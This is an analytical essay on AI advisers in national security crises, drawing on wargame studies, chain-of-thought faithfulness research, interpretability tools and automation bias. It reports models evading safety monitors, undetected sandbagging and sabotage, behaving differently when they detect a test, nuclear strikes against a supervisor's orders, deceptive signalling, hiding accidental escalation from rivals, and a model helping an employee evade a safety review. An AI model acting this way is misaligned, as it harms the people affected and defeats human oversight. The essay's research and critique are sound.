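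No one has put the same crisis to the same leaders repeatedly. This would be difficult because a president would remember the first answer and might repeat it to seem consistent, whereas each run of a model starts afresh. Jensen and colleagues collected no human answers and recommend that future researchers ask experts the same questions. They also decline to say how much agreement would be enough.

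Real crises don't show how consistent human decisions are, because leaders keep learning as they decide. Kennedy had heard new intelligence and days of argument by the time he switched from favoring an air strike on Cuba to choosing a blockade. Nobody can tell how much of that switch was random variation and how much was a response to good reasons.

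## Whether AI systems escalate more than people do

An AI adviser could give the same answer every time and still push every government that used it towards war. Gooen's argument therefore also depends on AI systems being no more warlike than the leaders they advise. Since 2024, researchers have tested this with wargames, simulated conflicts in which language models play the decision-makers. The models have often threatened or used nuclear weapons, but only one of the main studies gave people and models the same game, and its results were mixed.

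### Eight nations run by one model

Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, put language models in charge of eight fictional nations for 14 simulated days. In each game a single model ran all eight. Every day each nation chose from 27 actions, ranging from trade deals to nuclear attack, and another model then described the consequences. Games began with an invasion, a cyberattack or no incident, and each of five models played ten games from each starting point.

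They scored every action by severity, from −2 for a step towards peace to 60 for a nuclear attack, with non-violent escalation at 12 and violence at 28. A nation's daily score is the sum of its action scores. These are the results for games that began without an incident.

| Model | Violent but non-nuclear actions | Nuclear actions | Average escalation score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 2.00% | 0.21% | 20.9 |
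| GPT-4-Base | 5.65% | 7.08% | 19.1 |
| GPT-4 | 0% | 0% | 9.8 |
| Claude 2.0 | 0.03% | 0% | 4.8 |
| Llama-2-Chat | 2.58% | 0.20% | 4.4 |

The average score is a poor measure of danger. Llama had the lowest score in the table even though it took four nuclear actions in ten games, while GPT-4 scored more than twice as high without taking any violent actions. GPT-4 scored higher because it took about three times as many actions as Llama, and many small provocations add up to a high score.

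GPT-4-Base lacks the extra training that teaches a model to follow instructions and avoid harm. The reason it generated for one nuclear attack was "We have it! Let's use it." Companies don't offer such a model to governments as a finished product, but the difference between its behavior and GPT-4's suggests that this training restrains a model considerably.

Sudden jumps in the escalation score matter more to the dispute over unpredictability than the averages do. In some GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 games the score rose by more than 50% in one day, and when the researchers read through the games, they found no pattern that would have let them predict the jumps. Average scores were higher at the end than at the start in every condition, but most of these increases were not statistically significant.

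Rivera and colleagues call the study an illustrative proof of concept. Even the games without an initial incident weren't really neutral, because some nations' descriptions gave them the goal of overturning the existing world order. No people played, so when the researchers say that people in similar wargames tend to be more cautious, they are relying on other games with other rules. They also cite J. R. Emery, who found that heavily automated wargames were more likely to end in nuclear use long before language models existed, perhaps because the programs left out the moral and human consequences of war.

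The problem has not clearly gone away in later models. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) describes a 2025 study by Xu and colleagues that found similar behaviour in 12 newer models, including nuclear strikes against a supervisor's orders. The study also found that stronger reasoning did not reduce the risk.

Before their nuclear benchmark, the Center for Strategic and International Studies and Scale AI ran a broader one on foreign policy. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (Elbaum and Panter, 2025) summarises this earlier benchmark, in which seven models answered questions about 400 scenarios on escalation, intervention, cooperation and alliances, producing 66,000 question-and-answer pairs. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, escalated far more than Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The models were most aggressive when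 they acted for the United States or the United Kingdom. But in the later nuclear benchmark, Jensen and colleagues found that the United States received the fewest nuclear recommendations of any country. A government can't assume that a tendency found in one set of models and questions will appear in another.

### Experts and models in the same crisis

In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) compare language models directly with people. They gave the same crisis scenario to 214 national security experts in 48 teams and to teams simulated by GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o. In the scenario, an American aircraft carrier and its escorts meet a large number of Chinese militia boats near Taiwan, and the players advise the president. They first recommend rules for using a new AI-enabled weapon. Regardless of their advice, the president then uses the weapon, which misfires and causes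 Chinese casualties, and the players recommend what to do next.

The researchers ran 80 games with each model. The model wrote a discussion among six imaginary players, whose backgrounds came from the first 107 experts, and then stated the team's decision. There were 21 possible actions over the two rounds. GPT-3.5 chose 16 of them about as often as the experts did, while GPT-4 matched the experts on 10 and GPT-4o on 9. A match means only that the researchers could not detect a difference, which is a fairly weak standard with 48 human teams.

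The remaining differences were mixed. In the first round, all three models were more likely than the experts to order forces to hold fire unless fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more likely to let the AI weapon select targets. Of the human teams that made a de-escalatory choice in the first round, 65% acted aggressively in the second, compared with 73% for GPT-4, 85% for GPT-3.5 and 86% for GPT-4o. The human figure could plausibly be between 50% and 78%, so the gap with GPT-4 may be due to chance.

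How aggressive the models seemed compared with people also depended on whether the researchers had them write a discussion before deciding. The models chose fewer aggressive actions without the discussion. Adding it brought GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 closer to the experts' level of aggression, but took GPT-4o above it. It is worrying that this choice had so much influence, because an official might never think about it.

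The simulated discussions were also unlike real ones. The players made short statements and almost always agreed, even when the researchers told the model to make them argue. Describing all the players as strict pacifists, or all as aggressive sociopaths, made no significant difference to the decisions. These models could not have shown a president how a particular rival would behave, and they are now several generations old.

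### Three models as nuclear leaders

Kenneth Payne, a professor of strategy at King's College London, ran the most publicized tournament. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash led rival nuclear powers in 21 games totaling 329 turns. Each pair of models met six times, and each model played once against a copy of itself. The two states loosely resemble the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. State Alpha has far more nuclear warheads, while State Beta has a much larger army.

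On every turn, each model assessed the situation and forecast its rival's next move. It then announced what it intended to do (its signal) and privately chose what it would actually do (its action). Both sides chose at the same time from a ladder of 30 options. Payne gave each option a number, which the models did not see. Complete surrender is −95, a formal protest 3, all-out conventional war 100, a tactical nuclear strike on a military target 450, a threat to destroy cities 850 and an attack on them 1000.

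Each model played 14 games, counting both sides of its game against itself. The table shows the share of those games in which the model reached or exceeded each level.

| Model | Nuclear signalling (125+) | Tactical use (450+) | Strategic threat (850+) | All-out nuclear war (1000) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 100% | 86% | 64% | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 79% | 29% | 7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 93% | 64% | 36% | 14% |

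No model chose any of the eight options that Payne classes as concessions, which range from symbolic gestures of restraint to surrender. The mildest option chosen was to return all forces to their pre-crisis positions, which made up 6.9% of actions. That would be a retreat for a side that had already gained ground, so the finding that models made no concessions depends partly on how Payne defines a concession. Still, even models that were losing badly never offered a ceasefire.

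**Deadlines.** GPT-5.2 escalated further and won more often when games had a fixed deadline. Twelve games had a deadline of between 12 and 20 turns, while in the other nine the models knew only that play would stop after 40 turns at most. Without a deadline, GPT-5.2 lost all four of its games against other models and crossed the tactical threshold in one game out of six. With a deadline, it won six games out of eight and crossed the threshold in all eight. Its typical peak rose from 175 (moving tactical nuclear weapons forward) to 900. This difference is unlikely to be due to luck. If its nine crossings had fallen at random among its 14 games, the chance of at most one landing in the six open-ended games would be about 0.3%.

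In one game with a 12-turn deadline, Claude was close to total victory on turn 11. GPT-5.2 had failed to carry out an earlier nuclear threat, which Claude interpreted as weakening resolve. GPT-5.2 then threatened strategic nuclear strikes and won outright. It would have passed as a cautious model in a safety test with only open-ended scenarios.

**Signals.** Payne argues that Claude built trust at low stakes and exploited it at high stakes. Claude's actions matched its signals 84% of the time at the lower levels, but it went further than announced in 70% of middle-level actions and 60% of high-level ones. Part of this contrast may come from how the options are spaced on the ladder. Payne's overall measure counts an action as a match if it falls within 50 points of the signal. Conventional options are ten points apart or less, so announcing a formal protest and then sending troops over the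 border would count as a match. Most nuclear options are 75 to 150 points apart, so going a single step further than announced counts as a mismatch. The spacing doesn't as easily explain why Claude almost never did less than it had announced at the higher levels.

**Accidents.** The game sometimes replaced a chosen nuclear-level action with a more severe one, to imitate a technical failure or an unauthorised attack. Only the state responsible knew the escalation was unintended. Payne's prompts invited the models to consider admitting the accident, but none ever told its rival. The rivals treated the accidents as deliberate and drew conclusions from them about the other side's character. Kahneman and Renshon describe the same error in human leaders, and AI advice is supposed to correct it.

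### What happened in 95% of the games

The King's College London study reports 95% for two different results, which has caused confusion. Both sides made nuclear signals in 95% of the games, and at least one side reached 450 or higher in 95% of them. *We're doomed*, in Tom's Guide, reported that "AI models launched nuclear weapons in 95% of the wartime scenarios", while the university's announcement, *King's study finds AI chose nuclear signalling in 95% of simulated crises* (2026), applied the figure to threats.

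The second figure counts every game in which a model chose an option at 450 or above, including the threats at 850 and 950, so a game could be counted without a weapon exploding. Tom's Hardware's *AI chatbots used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of AI war games* takes the figure to mean that a weapon exploded in 20 of the 21 games. Payne says that a state made such a threat three times without the game having crossed into nuclear use. If that count is complete, models used nuclear weapons in at least 17 games, or 81%. Payne told Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026) that "almost all games" saw battlefield nuclear weapons deployed.

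The headlines were therefore wrong to treat 95% as a count of launches, although the corrected number is still worrying. They are more misleading if readers imagine missiles destroying cities. Models reached the top of the ladder only three times, and only once by choice, when Gemini chose it on the fourth turn of a scenario about an imminent enemy strike. The accident rule moved GPT-5.2 to the top the other two times, after it had chosen a final nuclear warning (950) in one case and a campaign of several tactical strikes (725) in the other.

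A post on the forum LessWrong, *Strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident*, objects that Payne's totals include these accidents. The objection is fair, because GPT-5.2's 14% in the last column of the table would be zero if the table counted only the actions it chose. Payne acknowledges this in his text but not in the table. Still, the accidents don't fully explain GPT-5.2's result. The rule raised an action by at most three steps, so it could produce all-out war only from 725 or higher, and GPT-5.2 had reached that level through its own choices.

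Counting the games that included nuclear use also makes it look more frequent than it was. The models made about 658 choices. Payne counts 28 at 450 or higher that were followed by another turn. Even if both sides also chose 450 or higher on the last turn of every game, the total would be 70, or about 11% of all choices. An average game included 31 choices across both sides. If each choice had an independent 5% chance of reaching 450, about 80% of games would still contain at least one (1 − 0.95³¹). Long games turn a modest rate per choice into a very high rate per game, which is one reason not to compare Payne's percentages with those from single questions.

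### A game that rewards the higher step

The design of Payne's game clearly encouraged escalation, and *AI goes nuclear* (2026) reports that a senior researcher at RAND, an American think tank, asked whether it did.

The side that chose the higher option on a turn gained territory, and the gain grew with the gap between the two choices. For example, if Alpha makes a tactical nuclear strike (450) while Beta mounts a major conventional attack (80), the gap is 370. If Beta instead stopped fighting and proposed a ceasefire (−15), the gap would be 465, and Beta would lose about a quarter more territory, before other adjustments. The models could not see these numbers, but they saw every past action and its result, so they could learn which kinds of moves gained territory.

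Another rule favoured using nuclear weapons over threatening to use them. Until one side had used a nuclear weapon, a threat to destroy cities counted for no more than a much milder nuclear threat. This gave a state a reason to carry out a tactical strike first, so that its gravest threats would have their full effect. Nuclear combat wore down both sides' armies, but civilian deaths did not affect the score. A state could attack its rival's capital and win, unless the rival chose the same action on the same turn. The two sides could not end a game by agreeing to a settlement.

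The briefings also encouraged escalation. All seven scenarios warned of heavy costs from losing or backing down. One said that success required decisive nuclear action before the enemy could strike. Another said that the nuclear taboo exists for good reason, but that "all options must be considered" when the alternative is national annihilation. Both scenarios had deadlines, so the change in GPT-5.2 could come from the deadlines, the frightening briefings that came with them, or both.

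Payne acknowledges that he can't fully separate the two. The best evidence for the deadline's own effect comes from a contest over mining rights, which threatened neither side with destruction. GPT-5.2 won both of its games there, with peaks between 450 and 725. But the scenario's description also emphasized that whoever held more territory on turn 15 would take everything. Playing the same scenario with and without a deadline would isolate the deadline's effect.

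The game rewarded escalation, but its rules did not fully determine how the models played. Payne points out that the models behaved very differently under identical conditions. In a scenario about keeping the trust of allies, Claude and Gemini reached a threat to destroy cities within 16 turns, while two copies of GPT-5.2 played for 40 turns without going beyond nuclear signalling.

No people played the game, which is the most serious gap for comparing AI with people. Payne instead compares the models with history, in which no state has used a nuclear weapon since 1945. But a president who orders a strike expects real people to die, whereas a player in this game gains territory. Experts or students might well use nuclear weapons freely under the same rules. Payne also notes that the historical record is short and that leaders may not have faced enough pressure yet.

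He expected newer models to replace the ones he tested, and they have. Most of the published evidence on the newer models comes from single decisions, such as Chupilkin's ratings of willingness to go to war, rather than from long games. In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) describe their own wargame, in which AI players led two nuclear-armed nations with a long-standing border dispute. They say nobody yet knows the source of AI escalation.

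### What fifty words of instruction can change

If escalation depends so much on the set-up, officials may be able to reduce it. Elbaum and Panter tested this by rerunning the eight-nation game with Mistral-7B, a small model with little safety training that they chose as a hard case. They ran ten games for each change to the settings or instructions, and each addition to the roughly 1,800-word prompt was at most about 50 words long.

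| Change | Average escalation score | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None (temperature 1) | 6.37 | – |
| Temperature 0.5 | 3.96 | 38% |
| Temperature 0.01 | 3.33 | 48% |
| Instruction to weigh goals against unwanted reactions | 4.61 | 28% |
| Instruction to consider ways to de-escalate | 2.76 | 57% |

Adding a short summary of research on escalation to the prompt achieved only an 8% reduction. Asking the model to work through the problem evidently helped more than giving it background facts. With the de-escalation instruction, violent actions fell by more than 80% and nuclear actions disappeared. The nations still became more hostile over the 14 days, but their final score was 6.5 instead of 11.1.

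Elbaum and Panter conclude that calls to restrict language models in national security are premature. Their results show that escalation is not a fixed property of a model, which counts against treating Payne's percentages as a forecast. But they tested only one small model and could not measure whether the nations achieved their other goals. And if a model usually attacks, lowering the temperature would make it attack more consistently, as would taking a majority vote.

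A larger problem is that all eight nations received the same calming instruction, whereas a real government can only instruct its own system. Payne's open-ended games show what may happen when a restrained player meets an unrestrained one. GPT-5.2 held back, its opponents detected this, and it lost every game. Payne's scoring partly explains those losses, but officials would still want to know the disadvantages of restraint before ordering it.

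If 50 words can more than halve a model's aggression, a few careless or malicious words might greatly increase it. An official who writes "we must not look weak" at the top of a request may change the advice without meaning to.

### Playing a leader and advising one

These studies don't establish that AI systems escalate more than people. Lamparth and colleagues concluded that models can be more aggressive than experts, depending on the model and how it reaches its decision. They tested none of today's models. Payne cites them for a stronger claim, that models were significantly more aggressive. There is much stronger evidence that models differ greatly from one another, and that the same model can be mild in one setting and very aggressive in another.

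The role a model plays is a large part of the setting. GPT-5.2 took part in both Payne's tournament and the nuclear benchmark. When Jensen and colleagues asked it for recommendations, it advised nuclear use in under 0.01% of its answers on escalation. When Payne made it a head of state with a deadline, it crossed the tactical threshold in every game. A game offers about 16 chances to use a nuclear weapon instead of one, but at the adviser's rate that would still lead to nuclear use in less than 0.2% of games. The studies differ in too many other ways to attribute the whole gap to the role. Even so, the gap is large enough that people should not treat Payne's results as a measure of the advice GPT-5.2 would give.

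There are good reasons to expect a difference. One is that a model playing a leader is given a character as well as a task. Payne's briefing described the leader of State Beta as unpredictable and dramatic, with an "intuitive" style full of "bravado". Gemini later wrote that its intuitive and dramatic style was a tool for keeping rivals guessing, and Payne nicknamed it "The Madman". Gemini may to some extent have been playing the character it was given. Payne replies that each model played both leaders and kept its own style in either role. That is a reasonable answer, but it is hard to check with only 14 games per model.

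A leader in a game must also pick one action, which then happens. An adviser can lay out several options, say how unsure it is, or recommend waiting for better information, and its advice takes effect only if someone else acts on it. In the expert study, both the people and the simulated teams advised the president. That study is the only one of these games that directly compares AI with people, and it is also the closest to how governments say they will use AI. Its mixed results are therefore more relevant to Gooen's proposal than the nuclear strikes in Payne's tournament.

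An AI that only advises can also be dangerous. Rivera and colleagues think it is probably safer than one that acts, unless officials carry out its proposals with little thought. Slovic and Lin (2026) argue in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war* that current systems could amplify leaders' blind spots, speed up escalation and flood leaders with information in a crisis. An AI adviser could do all of this without ever recommending a nuclear strike.

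An AI adviser could also misjudge the enemy. Payne's tournament does offer evidence on this, because the models had to forecast their rival's move every turn. Claude's forecasts missed by 85 points on average, GPT-5.2's by 97 and Gemini's by 149. Among the conventional options, 85 points is nearly the distance from a formal protest to air strikes deep inside enemy territory. GPT-5.2 tended to predict too much restraint, and in 11% of its forecasts the rival's action was at least 200 points higher than predicted.

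Some of the worst prediction errors came just before defeat. Gemini identified the possibility that GPT-5.2's repeated empty warnings were hiding preparations for a real strike, but still predicted only a threat. GPT-5.2 reached the top of the escalation ladder that same turn. An adviser that made this mistake would have told its president to expect another bluff. A test of its tendency to escalate would not have detected the problem, because it had recommended nothing aggressive.

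## Whether AI reasoning can be inspected better than a leader's

Payne could describe Gemini's last mistake in detail because the model wrote an assessment on every turn and the game stored it. Historians have no record as complete of what Khrushchev expected Kennedy to do in October 1962. Records like Payne's support Gooen's claim that AI would make decisions more transparent.

Transparency covers a record of what an adviser recommended, a true account of why, and the ability to predict its next recommendation. One can exist without the others. A minister can publish every memo she receives without revealing, or even knowing, what persuaded her. Someone who has watched her vote against every tax rise for ten years can predict her next vote on one without reading any of the memos.

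### Logs and archives

AI clearly leaves better records than a leader does. Software can store every request and answer, with the date and the model's version, at almost no cost. For example, anyone can look up what eight models advised in each crisis in the nuclear benchmark by Jensen and colleagues.

Leaders also leave records, but these have gaps, and outsiders often wait decades to read them. President Kennedy secretly taped many of his meetings during the Cuban Missile Crisis. The public learned of the tapes in 1973, and historians published extensive transcripts in 1997. Until then, most readers relied on memoirs, above all Robert Kennedy's *Thirteen Days*, published in 1969, after his death. Theodore Sorensen, who edited it, admitted in 1989 that he had cut the explicit account of a secret deal in which the United States promised to remove its missiles from Turkey. So for twenty years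 readers could believe that firmness alone had made Khrushchev back down. On the tapes, Robert Kennedy also argues for tougher action than his book suggests.

Even the tapes captured only what people said while the recorder was running. A log of AI advice ends when the leader reads the advice, so it won't show why she accepted or rejected it. Governments can also withhold logs, and when AlgorithmWatch asked for the German digital minister's prompts, it got none.

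### Reasons that the reasoning leaves out

Many recent models write out intermediate steps before they answer. This text, which researchers call the chain of thought, looks like an adviser's private notes. Researchers call it faithful if it mentions what influenced the answer.

In Anthropic's 2025 study *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, researchers gave Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 multiple-choice questions with and without a hint that pointed to one of the answers. When the hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether the chain of thought mentioned it. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, reports that Claude's did so 25% of the time and DeepSeek's 39%. The chains that left the hint out tended to be longer than the ones that mentioned it, so a detailed explanation may still omit what influenced the answer. When further training taught models to exploit hints for reward,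 their reasoning mentioned this less than 2% of the time.

Young then ran the test on 12 models that anyone can download. Each model answered 498 questions seven times, once without a hint and once with each of six kinds of hint. The hints influenced 10,276 of the roughly 35,900 hinted answers. The share of those influenced answers in which the reasoning mentioned the hint ranged from 39.7% for the worst model to 89.9% for the best, DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Faithfulness therefore depends heavily on the model and can be well above 25%. The measured rate also depends on how the reasoning is judged, since three methods applied to the same 10,276 answers gave overall rates up to 12.9 percentage points apart.

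How often models mentioned a hint also depended on the kind of hint. When it played on their tendency to agree with other people's suggestions, they mentioned it in their reasoning only 53.9% of the time. This result is more worrying for governments than the average, because officials' requests often reveal what their boss wants. A model might recommend a blockade because the request made clear that the president favours one, then write two pages of reasoning about shipping lanes without mentioning that preference.

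Young also searched for words acknowledging a hint and found them in about 87.5% of the reasoning texts but only 28.6% of the final answers. A government that keeps only an AI adviser's final answers would discard most of the evidence about what influenced them.

The problem also occurs without planted hints, which are artificial. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) looked for contradictions in answers to ordinary questions. A model might answer yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, and yes again when the question is reversed, with a different plausible argument each time. At least one of those arguments can't be the real reason for its answer. Models that write long reasoning were more faithful, but not entirely.

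Defenders of chain of thought reply that an overseer doesn't need a perfect account. Young cites Baker and colleagues, who argue that the text can be very useful for catching dangerous behaviour even when it omits some influences. The important property for the overseer is monitorability, which is how reliably a reader of the text can spot the behaviour they are looking for.

By that standard, the newest evidence is discouraging. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, and OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that its reasoning is harder to monitor than its predecessor's, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what it writes in its reasoning and is less likely to include incriminating information. When testers told it to evade OpenAI's monitors, it could deliberately underperform in tests without being detected, and it sometimes completed sabotage tasks undetected too. The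 Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the model card, which reports lower monitorability at most output lengths.

Most of these results come from tests in which OpenAI instructed the model to hide. Astra broke security and safety restrictions less often than Sol overall, and OpenAI found no sign of secret reasoning inside innocent-looking text. OpenAI concludes that the risk may be largely confined to tasks that need little reasoning. That is only partly reassuring for a government, because although comparing a blockade with an air strike takes a lot of reasoning, slanting a one-paragraph intelligence summary takes very little.

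The design of future models may matter more than Astra itself. Fortune (2026) reports that Astra uses looped Transformers, which pass the model's internal state through the same layers several times, so the model can do more of its work without producing text. Several safety experts told Fortune that they mainly feared the precedent, because other companies might take the technique further until nobody could read a model's reasoning at all. One of them, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, urged Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, to lead work on an industry-wide standard. Gizmodo points out that Pachocki had already co-written a 2025 paper that called chain-of-thought monitoring valuable but "fragile".

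### Looking inside the model

Researchers can also try to read a model's activations, the long lists of numbers that represent the state of its computation at each step. In 2026 Anthropic researchers described a new method in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They measured how a small change in the activations alters the model's chance of writing each possible word or word fragment, now or later, and averaged this effect over a thousand texts. They can then use the averages to turn a new set of activations into a short list of words that the model is disposed to use, whether or not it ever does.

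These lists contained ideas that were missing from the model's output, including words about leverage and manipulation in tests of its conduct, and signs that it had detected a bug in code it was only reading. According to Anthropic, when researchers blocked these representations, Claude still chatted normally but lost its higher-order abilities.

However, if "retaliation" and "Taiwan" appear on the list of words, officials learn that the model represented both ideas, but not how either one changed the advice. The researchers call the method approximate and incomplete, partly because it only finds ideas that fit in a single word or fragment.

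In *Would this change your answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) tested whether tools for reading a model's activations help predict its behaviour. They gave an AI agent the record of an exchange with the model and a proposed change to the prompt, and asked how likely the change was to alter the model's behaviour. Some agents could also use one of three such tools. None of the tools improved the predictions, and this held for agents built on models from three companies. The tools usually picked up both the relevant part of the prompt and the behaviour, but hardly ever connected the two. One tool's output stated the causal link in only 0.6% of the cases where one existed.

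That tool, the natural language autoencoder, can produce descriptions that are accurate but unhelpful. One model describes the activations in English, and a second model tries to rebuild them from the description alone. Training rewards a good reconstruction. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) cites an experiment in which the descriptions picked out the right activations from 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, though the experimenter did not take this as evidence that the descriptions were good. A description can identify activations without explaining them, just as "the man in the red hat" can identify someone in a crowd without explaining what he is doing there.

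The same kinds of tool had succeeded in earlier tests on models with an implanted secret. Karvonen and colleagues think the tools succeeded because the secret shows up as a concept that doesn't belong in the conversation. If they are right, a government might use these tools to look for a hidden instruction that someone had trained into its adviser, but would learn much less from them about why the adviser favoured sanctions.

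An AI adviser's activations can still contain information that its words leave out. *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles* (2026) cites research in which a simple statistical model could predict from a language model's activations whether its answer was right, while the language model's stated confidence was almost useless. A president who reads "high confidence" at the top of an AI's assessment may therefore be relying on a poor indicator of whether the assessment is right.

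### What people know about their own reasons

Leaders can explain themselves in interviews and memoirs, but even sincere explanations can be wrong. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) reviewed experiments in which researchers had changed people's behaviour themselves and so knew the cause. In one of Nisbett and Wilson's own studies, shoppers compared four identical pairs of stockings and preferred the pair on the far right to the pair on the far left by almost four to one. None mentioned the position, and nearly all denied that it had affected them. Language models can also favour a position in a list, as Jensen and colleagues found with Llama.

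Daryl Bem and Keith McConnell had people write essays against their own opinions. Those who felt they had chosen freely to do so shifted towards the view they had argued for. When asked what they had believed a week earlier, they gave their new opinion and reported no change. Similarly, a retired prime minister who writes in her memoirs that she always doubted the war may honestly remember it that way, even if she supported it at the time.

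Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their behaviour with theories about what usually causes it, rather than by observing their own minds. These explanations are right when the real cause is obvious and plausible. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2006) tested such explanations in *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know*. Participants chose the more attractive of two photographed faces, and the researchers secretly handed them the one they had rejected. Many did not notice, and gave reasons for a choice they had not made.

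Critics objected that Nisbett and Wilson never defined the mental processes they said people cannot report, and that some of their statistics were poor. A reanalysis of one experiment found that participants did have some access to their reasons. Hurlburt (1990), in *Sampling Normal and Schizophrenic Inner Experience*, treats Nisbett and Wilson's debate with Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon as typical of polarised positions on introspection. Ericsson and Simon defended reports that people give while working on a problem, but were more doubtful about explanations given afterwards. AI has some advantage here because a chain of thought resembles thinking aloud, whereas a leader's memoir explains decisions long afterwards.

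But a leader who thinks aloud is usually trying to persuade someone, and a model's chain of thought may also omit what matters. Nobody has measured how often presidents mention their real reasons, so we have no human figure to compare with Young's 40% to 90%. The evidence does not establish whether leaders or models give the truer account.

It is also unclear whether outsiders can predict an AI's next decision more easily than a leader's. On 19 September 1962, American intelligence agencies judged that the Soviet Union was unlikely to base nuclear missiles in Cuba, although the first had already arrived. An AI model's answers can vary between runs, which limits how accurately anyone can predict them. If a model recommends a blockade in 80% of runs, even a perfect forecaster will be wrong about one answer in five.

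### Changing one fact and asking again

Officials can test an AI system in a way they can't test a leader, by asking it the same question with a single fact changed. Karvonen and colleagues automated this with software that finds an odd answer, edits the prompt in 5 to 15 ways, and collects 30 new answers to each version. A complete investigation cost one or two dollars. In one case, Google's Gemma model misdescribed a short piece of code in 26 of 30 answers. After the software renamed two variables from "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", the error appeared in only one of 30. In another case, a model helped an employee secretly evade a safety review and legal oversight, which the software traced to an instruction to be "direct, honest, and bold".

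A military staff could do the same. Elbaum and Panter imagine an officer at US European Command who gives a model data on Russian troop movements and asks how to deter an attack. Suppose the model recommends sending an armoured brigade to the border in 24 of 30 runs, and its reasoning cites two Russian divisions and their new field hospitals. The officer then changes the brief one item at a time. The results might look like these, which are invented for illustration.

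| Change to the brief | Runs that recommend the brigade | Difference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24 of 30 (80%) | – |
| No field hospitals | 21 of 30 (70%) | −10 points |
| A small battalion instead of two divisions | 5 of 30 (17%) | −63 points |
| No remark that the commander wants a show of strength | 8 of 30 (27%) | −53 points |

Two sets of 30 runs can easily differ by 20 percentage points by chance, so the hospitals may have had no effect. The officer would need about 300 runs of each version to be likely to detect a real ten-point difference. The other two effects are far too large to be luck. The size of the Russian force affected the recommendation, as it should, but so did the commander's remark, which did not appear in the model's reasoning. Without the remark, the model would usually have recommended something else, and the commander ought to know this before he treats the advice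 as independent support for his own view.

Changing one fact at a time can miss the influence of facts that support the same conclusion. If satellite images and an intercepted message both show the divisions, the answer may change only if both are deleted. A brief with ten facts has 45 pairs, so testing each pair 30 times means 1,350 more answers. Testing every combination would take 1,024 versions of the brief, which is still feasible for a machine, though perhaps not during a crisis.

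The method also makes unreliable explanations more useful, because officials can test them. In a small sample of answers that Jensen and colleagues read closely, a quarter of those advising China cited its promise not to use nuclear weapons first. An analyst could add a sentence to the scenarios withdrawing the promise and run them again. If the advice stayed the same, the promise was probably not the reason for its restraint.

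Researchers cannot test in a similar way whether Kennedy would still have chosen the blockade if the photographs had arrived a week later. They can give hundreds of officials altered versions of a scenario, one version each, but this shows only what sways officials on average.

### When a re-run is not the same test

Re-running an AI adviser requires the original brief, which is secret in a crisis. The government can investigate its own adviser, but its rival, its parliament and its voters usually can't. Legibility is about what outsiders can understand, so re-running helps Gooen's case less than it first appears to. Auditors with security clearance could partly solve this problem at home, but they wouldn't help a worried adversary.

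An inquiry also needs the original system. Jensen and colleagues stress that their findings hold only for the versions they tested, and that a model with its own instructions, documents and tools may behave differently from the bare model. An inquiry that opens two years after a crisis may find that the supplier has replaced the model, or that a search tool now returns different pages. To keep the original system available, a government would have to store the model and the documents, settings and search results it used. It can do so if the model runs on its own computers, but with a commercial service it would need the supplier's agreement.

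The hardest problem is that models may behave differently when they detect a test, as Chupilkin's models did when the prompt included a sentence saying it was a test. A model can also react to a test without mentioning it. In Anthropic's work on internal states, representations of words such as "fake" and "fictional" sometimes appeared in the model's activations during safety tests. When the researchers removed those representations, the model could show harmful tendencies it had not shown before.

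An altered brief could easily set off this reaction. If the officer deletes the field hospitals from the text but leaves them on a map, the contradiction may make the brief look like an exercise, and the model's advice may change for that reason alone. A model might also treat a genuine emergency as a game, because most writing about nuclear crises is history, fiction or wargaming. If the supplier gives them access, officials could compare the activations from the real request with those from the re-run and look for signs of either error.

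## What leaders and officials do with AI advice

Even if an AI adviser is consistent, restrained and easy to inspect, it will steady a government only if people use its advice well. They can reject good advice or accept bad advice without checking it, and both mistakes have killed people. In 1988 an American warship, the USS Vincennes, shot down an Iranian airliner with 290 people on board. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026) recount in *What is Human in Judgment?* that the ship's combat system had correctly identified the plane as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. Accidents with Patriot air defences killed three people in 2003, and Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, partly attribute them to an established practice of relying on the automatic settings.

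Leaders and officials may reject good advice because it comes from a machine, which psychologists call algorithm aversion. They may also accept a machine's output without enough checking, which is called automation bias. Leaders can also choose or instruct an AI adviser so that it agrees with them, in which case following its advice changes very little.

### Too much trust and too little

Horowitz and Kahn tested how 9,000 adults in the United States, Russia, China, France, Australia, Japan, South Korea, Sweden and the United Kingdom responded to AI advice. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether a partly hidden aircraft belonged to their own side or the enemy. In most rounds, they then received a recommendation from a human analyst or an AI and could change their answer. The recommendations were right or wrong at random.

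The people least familiar with AI had a 19% chance of switching their answer after AI advice. The chance peaked at 29% among people with more familiarity and fell to 22% among the most familiar. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to how beginners in many fields become overconfident once they know a little. If they are right, a one-hour briefing on AI could make a minister more likely to over-trust it. But they counted every switch, including those to the right answer, and they compared people with different levels of familiarity instead of teaching anyone about AI.

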